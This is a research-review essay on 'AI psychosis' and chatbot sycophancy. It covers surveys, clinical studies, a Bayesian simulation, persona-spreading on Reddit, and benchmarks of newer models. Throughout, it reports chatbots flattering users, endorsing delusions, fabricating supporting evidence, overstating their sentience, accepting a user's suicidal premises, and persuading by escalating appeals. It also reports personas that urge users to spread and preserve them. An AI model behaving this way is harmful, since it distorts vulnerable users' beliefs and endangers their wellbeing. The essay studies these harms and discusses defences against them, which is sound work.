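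Pressman's timeline starts in August 2023, when the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a journal whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. It also includes an October 2024 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and a debate that autumn about whether some AI researchers had grown too attached to Claude. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, "glazes too much", meaning it flatters people. Within days, someone started a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis", and Rolling Stone soon ran a long article on the subject.

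This sequence fits the idea that flattery caused the cases, but Pressman warned that the affair also had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic". With 122 million people using ChatGPT every day, some would have their first psychotic break around the time they started using it, even if it had no effect on them. One reader added that reports of harm get far more attention than reports of help, and cited a study in which 3 percent of the chatbot users interviewed said, unprompted, that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide.

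Pressman nonetheless thought that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to say what validates the user whether or not it is true, was a real problem. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like praise, so training pushes the model to give it. Users also rate answers immediately, so the ratings don't penalise advice that feels good at first but does harm later. One user told Pressman that ChatGPT had taught them a lot until they reached the limits of their knowledge, then kept encouraging them as they veered into nonsense, even when they told it to stop. He thought that ChatGPT's memory made this worse by carrying the same story into each new conversation, and that isolated users had nobody else to correct them.

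Later research found the incentive he described. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received more approval than average.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label them. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but its successor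 GPT-5 was also sycophantic. The study has no comparison group of people who came to no harm, so it cannot establish that flattery made the difference, since chatbots may flatter unharmed users just as much.

### What other people would laugh at

Hundreds of millions of people used the same flattering chatbots without developing delusions. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2025, tries to explain what normally protects them. He starts with a Russian television hoax of the early 1990s, in which a performance artist argued that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he turned into one. By one estimate, 11.3 million viewers took it seriously. Alexander concludes that most people reject absurd ideas because others would laugh at them, rather than because they understand what is wrong with the ideas. They begin to waver when a source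 that seems official treats an absurd idea as sensible, and he thinks some people see AI as such a source.

Someone who talks mostly to a chatbot no longer hears other people laugh at their odd ideas. Alexander compares this to folie à deux, a rare condition in which a psychotic person passes a delusion on to someone who lives with them and sees hardly anyone else. Separating the two usually cures the second person. With a chatbot, neither side has to start out deluded. The user suggests an odd idea, the chatbot restates it slightly more strongly, and the idea seems more certain with each exchange.

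Alexander expects four types of case. Some people were already psychotic, and the chatbot helps them elaborate their delusions. Others had a mild tendency towards crank theories, which the chatbot brings into the open. A third group had a weak understanding of the world but would have stayed normal around ordinary people. In a few people, a slightly odd belief causes excitement and loss of sleep, which lead to wilder beliefs and finally to a full manic episode.

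Alexander does not mention Goetz, but his theory resembles Goetz's idea of cultural immunity, in which a community protects its members by tacitly agreeing on what to ignore. In both accounts, people are protected by those around them and need not know why it works. They lose that protection by reasoning too much in Goetz's account, and by a change in who they spend time with in Alexander's. The theory also points to a weakness in Alexander's 2013 advice that most people should reject whatever sounds weird, because people learn what sounds weird from one another and a chatbot can change their sense of it.

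Brooks fits only part of this theory, because he had friends and told them what was happening. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, replied, "You might be onto something!" and was soon caught up in the delusion, as were others. They were no better than Brooks at judging the mathematics, and ChatGPT's apparent authority seems to have mattered more than isolation.

### Alexander's survey

To estimate how common such cases were, Alexander surveyed 4,156 of his readers without telling them the topic in advance. He asked whether they had seen signs of AI psychosis in themselves, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends, and they reported 77 cases. He assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers besides the 100 friends, so the survey covered 4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, of whom about 1 in 8,000 had shown signs of AI psychosis. Since chatbots had been popular for only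 a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

The result depends on the assumed size of these circles. If readers know only 50 people well enough to notice a delusion, the same 77 cases give a rate of about 1 in 2,700. Alexander tested his method by asking how many people in the same circles had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3 percent for twins, compared with a known 0.4 percent, and 1.2 percent for Michaels, compared with 1.3 percent. This is good evidence that 150 is about right for facts that people readily know. But someone can know a distant friend's name without knowing what he discusses with ChatGPT, and Alexander accepts that his figure covers only cases that friends would notice.

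Lay diagnosis can also inflate the count. Alexander found 66 of the readers' descriptions clear enough to classify, and 6 of these did not seem psychotic at all. Of the other 60, 19 already had a psychotic illness, and 19 had other major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 had no known risk factors and had merely picked up odd ideas. Only 6 had no known risk factors and had become fully psychotic. These 6 were a tenth of the 60, so Alexander put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. (These groups come from the replies and do not match the four types in his theory.)

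That estimate rests on six secondhand reports, and chance could easily have doubled or halved the number. "No known risk factors" means only that the reader who reported the case did not mention any. The clinical report *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic and who understood well how language models work. She was also taking a stimulant for ADHD and had a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call. If a friend who didn't know about the medication or the lost sleep had reported her case, it might have been counted with those six. The strict rate also leaves out everyone whose existing illness a chatbot made worse, so it is not an estimate of how many people chatbots harm.

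Another complication is that psychiatrists do not usually call a belief a delusion if many people share it. Alexander pointed out that a thousand people therefore count as psychotic if chatbots lead each of them to a different crazy belief, but not if social media leads them all to the same one. He wondered whether this was a real difference or "an accounting convention".

### Personas that ask users to spread them

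Some chatbot users came to hold the same beliefs. Adele Lopez described them in "The Rise of Parasitic AI", a LessWrong post from September 2025. While studying AI psychosis, she looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and kept finding a mystical chatbot character that prompts users to spread it. She named it the spiral persona. These characters write at length about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She expected far more than 115 because she had not recorded every case she saw, had searched only about half of the Reddit forums on one list, and knew of similar communities on other sites. Some users presumably never post about their chatbots. These are good reasons to expect more than 115 cases, but they don't establish how many more, so her range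 is a rough guess.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and then a sudden surge at the start of April. She mainly blamed an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, because the notoriously flattering update came too late in April to explain the surge.

In a typical case, the user announces in April that their ChatGPT has "awakened". In May they post a manifesto by the chatbot's persona, which helps write most of their comments from then on. By June the user and persona have a joint project, such as starting a forum, campaigning for AI rights, publishing prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or saving a description of the persona so that it can continue in another model. By July the persona may be writing nearly everything the user posts, and some users relay long conversations between their personas. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI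 withdrew GPT-4o, though the company restored the model within days after users protested.

Lopez borrows the word "parasite" from biology, where a parasite needs no intentions. She calls a persona parasitic only if it both gets itself copied and harms the user. Most of her cases did not involve psychosis, and some users seemed to benefit. She still thought most cases were parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. One commenter quoted a version of the post that called most cases "clearly" parasitic, and objected that this was "deeply unsupported". The post now says only that most cases seem parasitic to her.

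Another commenter complained that Lopez had left out what the users believed. If they think the persona is a sentient being in trouble, posting its manifesto is misguided altruism, and the comparison with parasites explains little. And no one can predict which personas will spread without knowing why people choose to help them. Lopez replied that she had not wanted to expose strangers or psychoanalyse them, and that a willing host can still have a parasite. The second point defends her use of the word "parasite" but does not help with prediction.

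Lopez's method may also overstate how contagious the personas are, because she searched public posts, where personas that urge their users to post are more likely to appear. She reports that GPT-4o produced the personas "out of nowhere", so thousands of people could have met the same character independently because they were using the same model. She tried a few of the published prompts, and they worked about half the time. This shows that personas can be copied between users, but it doesn't measure how often that happened.

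### What the 2026 studies counted

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) covers 73 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose main diagnosis included psychosis and whose health records from December 2022 to April 2026 contained terms such as "ChatGPT". Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis and that 17 had had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records did not show that they had ever talked to a chatbot. This last group supports Pressman's warning, since AI can evidently be the subject of a delusion without causing it.

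Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 61 percent were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other groups. In 64 percent, the raters thought the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem. The 28 cases do not give a rate without the total number of psychotic patients at the centre, and the search would have missed anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots. The researchers note that most cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the search period also came after it, and ChatGPT had far more users by then.

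According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, researchers in a Danish study searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for mentions of chatbots. Moore and colleagues, citing the study, report that a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 of the patients, or about 1 in 1,400. The figure covers harm of any kind to people already in psychiatric care, so it is of little use for estimating how common chatbot delusions are in the general population.

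Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), asked about experiences instead of diagnoses. Their online survey in July 2025 compared 241 American AI users aged 18 to 25 who scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk with 605 who scored low. In the high-risk group, 28 percent agreed that AI can reveal that they are a special, unique or powerful person, compared with 9 percent of the low-risk group. Seventeen percent of the high-risk group and 3 percent of the low-risk group agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them. Across all 16 statements, agreement ranged from 13 to 31 percent in the high-risk group and from 3 to 15 percent in the low-risk group.

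Even the lowest of these percentages is about 300 times Alexander's rate of 1 in 10,000, but people can agree with a statement without having a delusion. The statement that people in both groups agreed with most often was that AI is basically a means for the powerful to gain control over everyone else, which could be an ordinary political opinion. The screening questionnaire also includes questions about unusual experiences, so people who report them there are likely to report them about AI as well, even if AI has had no effect on them.

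Sharma and colleagues had Claude classify 1.5 million of its own conversations with users from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076 percent of them, about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048 percent, about 1 in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

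Neither figure can be converted into a share of users. The 19 people Moore and colleagues studied had 4,761 conversations, or about 250 each, and a few such heavy users could account for many of the bad conversations. But data from a single week would miss most of the people who go through a short spiral at some point in a year.

The figures also come from a company reporting on its own product. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. But Sharma and colleagues published some unflattering results, including an apparent rise during 2025 in the share of rated conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They also say their figure for beliefs that users actually adopted is probably a lower bound, because people who act on a chatbot's mistake may never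 return to the conversation to report it.

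## Whether people can defend themselves against a persuasive chatbot

In a 2026 LessWrong essay, a therapist who writes as DaystarEld proposed calling AI psychosis "folie à machine", after folie à deux, and compared people's defenses against it to an immune system. People may notice that the ideas of a cult leader or a scammer are foreign to them. A chatbot, as far as DaystarEld can tell, has no agenda. It elaborates on whatever the user brings, in the user's vocabulary, so it is unlikely to offer anything that will "bounce off your info hygiene immune system". The user also helps build the belief and feels that they discovered it themselves.

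One of DaystarEld's childhood friends, a business owner who also inspects bridges, had "nearly 5000 pages of discourse" with an AI he called Lux while trying to unify Newton, Einstein and quantum physics. He thought he had been careful. He had asked Lux hundreds of times to check for errors, and it was always quick to admit the mistakes he pointed out. DaystarEld tried to show him what was wrong with his methods but only partly succeeded. The philosophy preprint *Folie à 1* similarly argues that people who think they trust a chatbot are really trusting themselves, and that the chatbot's resemblance to an agent hides this from them.

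Adele Lopez, who had described the spiral persona, disagreed in the comments. She argued that if chatbots fed each user whatever he was most susceptible to, users' beliefs would differ much more. Instead she kept finding the same themes of AI sentience and emancipation, unification and harmony, with less conspiracy theory than cranks usually produce. She took this as a hint that the models have some agency. DaystarEld answered that the models are much alike, and that only certain kinds of people post about their chatbots.

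That answer explains the common themes without assuming agency. But it also weakens the claim that nothing foreign reaches the user, because some of the content evidently comes from the model. Nobody could warn people about a delusion tailored to them, but they can learn to recognise a recurring theme.

### A simulation of a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether perfect reasoning would protect a user. They simulated conversations about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, to which the true answer is yes. Each round has four steps:

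1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
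4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues tried 11 rates from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate. Every user started out 50 percent sure of the falsehood, and the researchers counted how many ever became at least 99 percent sure.

A trusting user thinks that a message supporting the false claim has probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is not. Each such message therefore multiplies her odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each opposing message divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears 12 more messages for the claim than against it, her odds rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is 99.2 percent sure the claim is true.

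With an impartial chatbot, only two messages in five support the falsehood, so the chance that these ever outnumber the opposing messages by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. A flattering chatbot makes this far more likely, because what the user hears depends on what she says. If the chatbot always flatters, a user who is 60 percent sure of the falsehood hears support for it 60 percent of the time. A net six supporting messages raise her confidence from 50 to 92 percent, and she then hears support 92 percent of the time. At this setting, half the simulated users ended up sure of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which way they happened to lean early on. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the flattering one at every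 rate.

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot to invent anything, which reduced the spirals but did not end them. When a user voices the falsehood, a truthful but flattering chatbot can choose between two pieces of real evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth. It can therefore support the falsehood 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent of the time, while an impartial reply would support it 40 percent of the time. Most of what a user hears while voicing the falsehood will therefore be true statements that support it.

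The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot may be a flatterer. She doesn't know how often it flatters, so she estimates the rate from its replies while also trying to answer the original question. Informed users spiralled much less at every rate, but between 0.1 and 0.5 they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upwards, spirals became rarer again because the chatbot agreed so often that users could detect the flattery. When the two remedies were combined, so that informed users faced a truthful flatterer, spirals kept rising with the rate. They were also more common than with a lying flatterer, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than invention.

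The paper's title makes this sound bleaker than it is. The trusting user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so her errors are unsurprising. The informed user is the better test, and she does well. If she understands how her source works, she should be wrong only about one time in a hundred when she is 99 percent sure. Averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, no more than about 1 in 99 informed users can ever become that sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

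Real users may do worse. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but kept talking to it. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed flattery became sceptical, but others did not mind it, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

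In Chandra and colleagues' paper, an informed user who meets a chatbot that always flatters her ends up practising what Scott Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness, though the paper doesn't mention him. She realises that the chatbot would agree with her whether or not she was right, so she gives its messages a likelihood ratio near 1 and stays near her prior of 50 percent. Unlike Alexander, who had learned to distrust pseudohistory before he opened the next book, she has to learn to distrust the chatbot during the conversation, so one that is honest half the time is more dangerous to her than one that never is. She could avoid the danger by ignoring every chatbot, but she would then learn nothing from impartial ones. Over 100 rounds, an impartial chatbot gives on average 20 more messages for the truth than against it, enough to make a trusting user more than 99.9 percent sure of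 the right answer.

The loop in the simulation also seems to occur in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of people who had reported psychological harm. A statistical model in which user and chatbot each influenced the other's delusional statements fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and the users in 15.3 percent of theirs.

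But the simulated user has no other source of evidence, such as a friend, a study or an experiment. A single outside result that is 130 times as likely if her theory is false as if it is true would cancel the effect of all 12 of the chatbot's messages.

### Checks from outside the conversation

Most of the practical advice on LessWrong is about how to get such a result. The user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, and points out that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs. A reader of DaystarEld's essay singled out one of the post's checks, showing the idea to a fresh chatbot as somebody else's work. This removes the first step in the simulation, because a chatbot that doesn't know what the user thinks cannot take the user's side. It also fits Brooks's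 experience with Gemini.

The reader added that the user should ideally seem sceptical of the idea. This is risky, since a sycophantic chatbot may agree with the scepticism, and its rejection would then be as uninformative as its praise. It would be better to ask neutrally, or to ask twice, once as a believer and once as a doubter. If the verdict changes with the framing, the framing is swaying the chatbot, so the verdict is no evidence about the idea. In a comment, eggsyntax also declined to rule out real breakthroughs in advance. As chatbots improve at research, more of these ideas will be right, and a good check will be more useful than a general presumption against them.

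JustisMills addressed a different group in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*. The post lists experiences that readers may have had, such as a chatbot choosing a name for itself (often "Nova") and expressing gratitude or spiritual bliss about its new identity. The list can work only because Lopez is right that the cases are alike. Someone who thinks their own Nova is unique learns that other people have had the same experience. Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky in much the same way, by finding out how many other cranks were equally convincing.

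Another commenter on DaystarEld's essay suggested a check that doesn't require a second chatbot. A person whose conversations with someone have led somewhere unusual can set the arguments aside and suppose that the other party was aiming for exactly this state of mind. With a chatbot, the person can ask whether its training would have rewarded it for getting them to do what they are now doing. It plainly would have if they are spending hours hearing that they are a genius. The reply was that few people can do this even with another human, and that a chatbot's smooth reassurances wear the ability down. The check also can't show whether the idea is true, because training rewards correct answers too.

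One commenter planned that if a chatbot ever told him they had a new superpower together, he would use it to try to turn the price of a coffee into a fortune on prediction markets. His winnings would depend on whether his predictions were right, whereas a chatbot might just flatter him.

Arguing with the chatbot is a poor substitute for any of these. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort but kept its conclusion, and then it used a still wider range of appeals. This was nearly the opposite of the sycophancy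 in Brooks's case, where the chatbot agreed with him too readily. In both cases, the user could learn little by asking the same chatbot again. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the answers. Much newer models may behave differently, and a count of persuasive tactics does not measure how many consultants gave in to them.

### Practising resistance

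The LessWrong user kbear proposed "recreational llm psychosis" as a form of inoculation. Participants pick a slightly cranky physics theory, preferably one whose mathematics they don't understand, and discuss it with a chatbot for a limited number of messages. Kbear was confident beforehand that no real discovery would result, but was still surprised by the experience and wrote, "i was able to feel the hooks". Another user replied that people in a real spiral no longer even consider that they may have primed the model to agree. This user didn't know how to try out that state and didn't want to. Kbear accepted this, conceded that "inoculate" might be the wrong word, and compared the exercise to learning the name of a fallacy. The exercise may well teach people what the early stages feel like, but kbear started with a strong prior against the theory, and people in trouble lack that protection.

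Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a milder exercise in a controlled experiment. Their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, has people act as a language model being trained. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose whichever of two replies will earn the higher reward. About half of the 274 American participants did the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The money was imaginary, but participants were told to treat it as real.

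LLMimic cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. In the control group, 32.4 percent of those asked for money without a cause agreed to pay, and the same cut in their odds would lower that to about 22 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 65 percent for the reduction.

The tutorial reduced persuasion in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so it seems to have taught people to resist persuasion more than to judge it. This is some evidence for the standard complaint against epistemic learned helplessness. But the tutorial may also have helped people tell good requests from bad ones. Among people who gave money, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 on average against $62.45) and less to the chatbot that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82).

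Nobody knows why LLMimic worked. Participants scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire afterwards, but their scores did not predict whether they resisted persuasion, and trust in AI fell about equally in both groups. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts. Their chatbots also pushed a request of their own for a few minutes. DaystarEld thinks people can already recognise that kind of foreign influence, which is a different problem from a chatbot that spends three weeks agreeing with the user's own theory.

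### How newer models respond

Companies can also change the chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. After each user message, a newer model wrote the next reply and another model judged it. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. In the last column, which covers conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, a higher figure is better.

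| Model | Endorses the delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |

The differences between companies are large, and newer models are not always safer. All four newer models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released others. The original replies look worst partly because Moore and colleagues chose the most harmful passages. GPT-4o did much better on a second attempt at the same material, perhaps also because the test leaves out the memory feature that carries a story from one chat to the next, so the scores may understate what happens in real use. Moore and colleagues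 warn that a good score does not show a model is clinically safe.

Most of the test uses at most 20 messages of history, far less than Brooks's 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, which used one escalating, simulated conversation. A longer history tended to make GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro worse, but it made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant more cautious. The real logs used by Moore and colleagues are the better guide because they come from many conversations with people who were in trouble.

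A chatbot's objections are not always enough either. Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* reports that when the simulated user in that study spoke of suicide as transcendence, Gemini objected but accepted the delusion's premises, warning that destroying the "hardware" would cut the user's connection and take them offline.

### Whether the label is fair

DaystarEld's essay takes seriously an objection from the writer DeepFates, who thinks "LLM psychosis" is a bad name that groups unrelated things together and keeps people from noticing what else may be happening. Some users given this label would have had a crisis anyway, and others may be asking reasonable questions about a new kind of machine.

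Lopez was annoyed at how quickly people call belief in chatbot sentience a delusion when many AI experts and philosophers of consciousness take the possibility seriously. DaystarEld agreed that her complaint was fair and offered to edit the essay, but still thought it more accurate to presume that present chatbots are not sentient, because so much of their apparently sentient behaviour depends on prompts that trigger it. Lopez's complaint also applies in part to *DelusionEval*, which counts a chatbot's misrepresentations of its sentience as "delusional" behaviour. A chatbot that flatly declares itself conscious is claiming more than anyone knows, but a user can think it might be conscious without making that mistake.

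DaystarEld defends the concept by saying that it depends on how well a person can still update on contrary evidence, not on how strange their beliefs are. In each case, the person has lost so much of this ability that they can no longer keep in touch with "consensus reality". A psychiatry resident pointed out in the comments that psychiatrists already draw a similar line between someone with an "overvalued idea", who will at least admit that a critic has a point, and someone with a true delusion, whose mind nothing will change. DeepFates had proposed tracking emergency-room visits related to schizophrenia, but DaystarEld expects these to miss most cases, because the people affected mostly still go to work and hold normal conversations.

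This is a better test than strangeness, but its appeal to consensus means it still partly measures strangeness, since the abolitionists were out of touch with consensus too. Refusing to yield to arguments can't be the symptom either, since Alexander recommends it. He would change his mind about the Bronze Age if the archaeologists changed theirs, so he could still be corrected. By this standard Brooks was never completely beyond correction, because one sceptical answer from Gemini was enough to end his belief.

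Claims that a chatbot is sentient are harder to check, since nobody agrees on what evidence would settle them, but one can still ask how a person came to believe them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user kept telling the model Qwen that it was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that family members were worried, it was answering, "You're not losing touch with reality." The researchers think nuanced replies about AI experience are better than flat denials, but they attribute these ones to sycophancy. Qwen would probably have given in to that much pressure whether or not it had any experiences, so its agreement was almost no evidence of sentience. Someone who reached the same belief through the philosophical arguments could still be persuaded out of it by a better argument.
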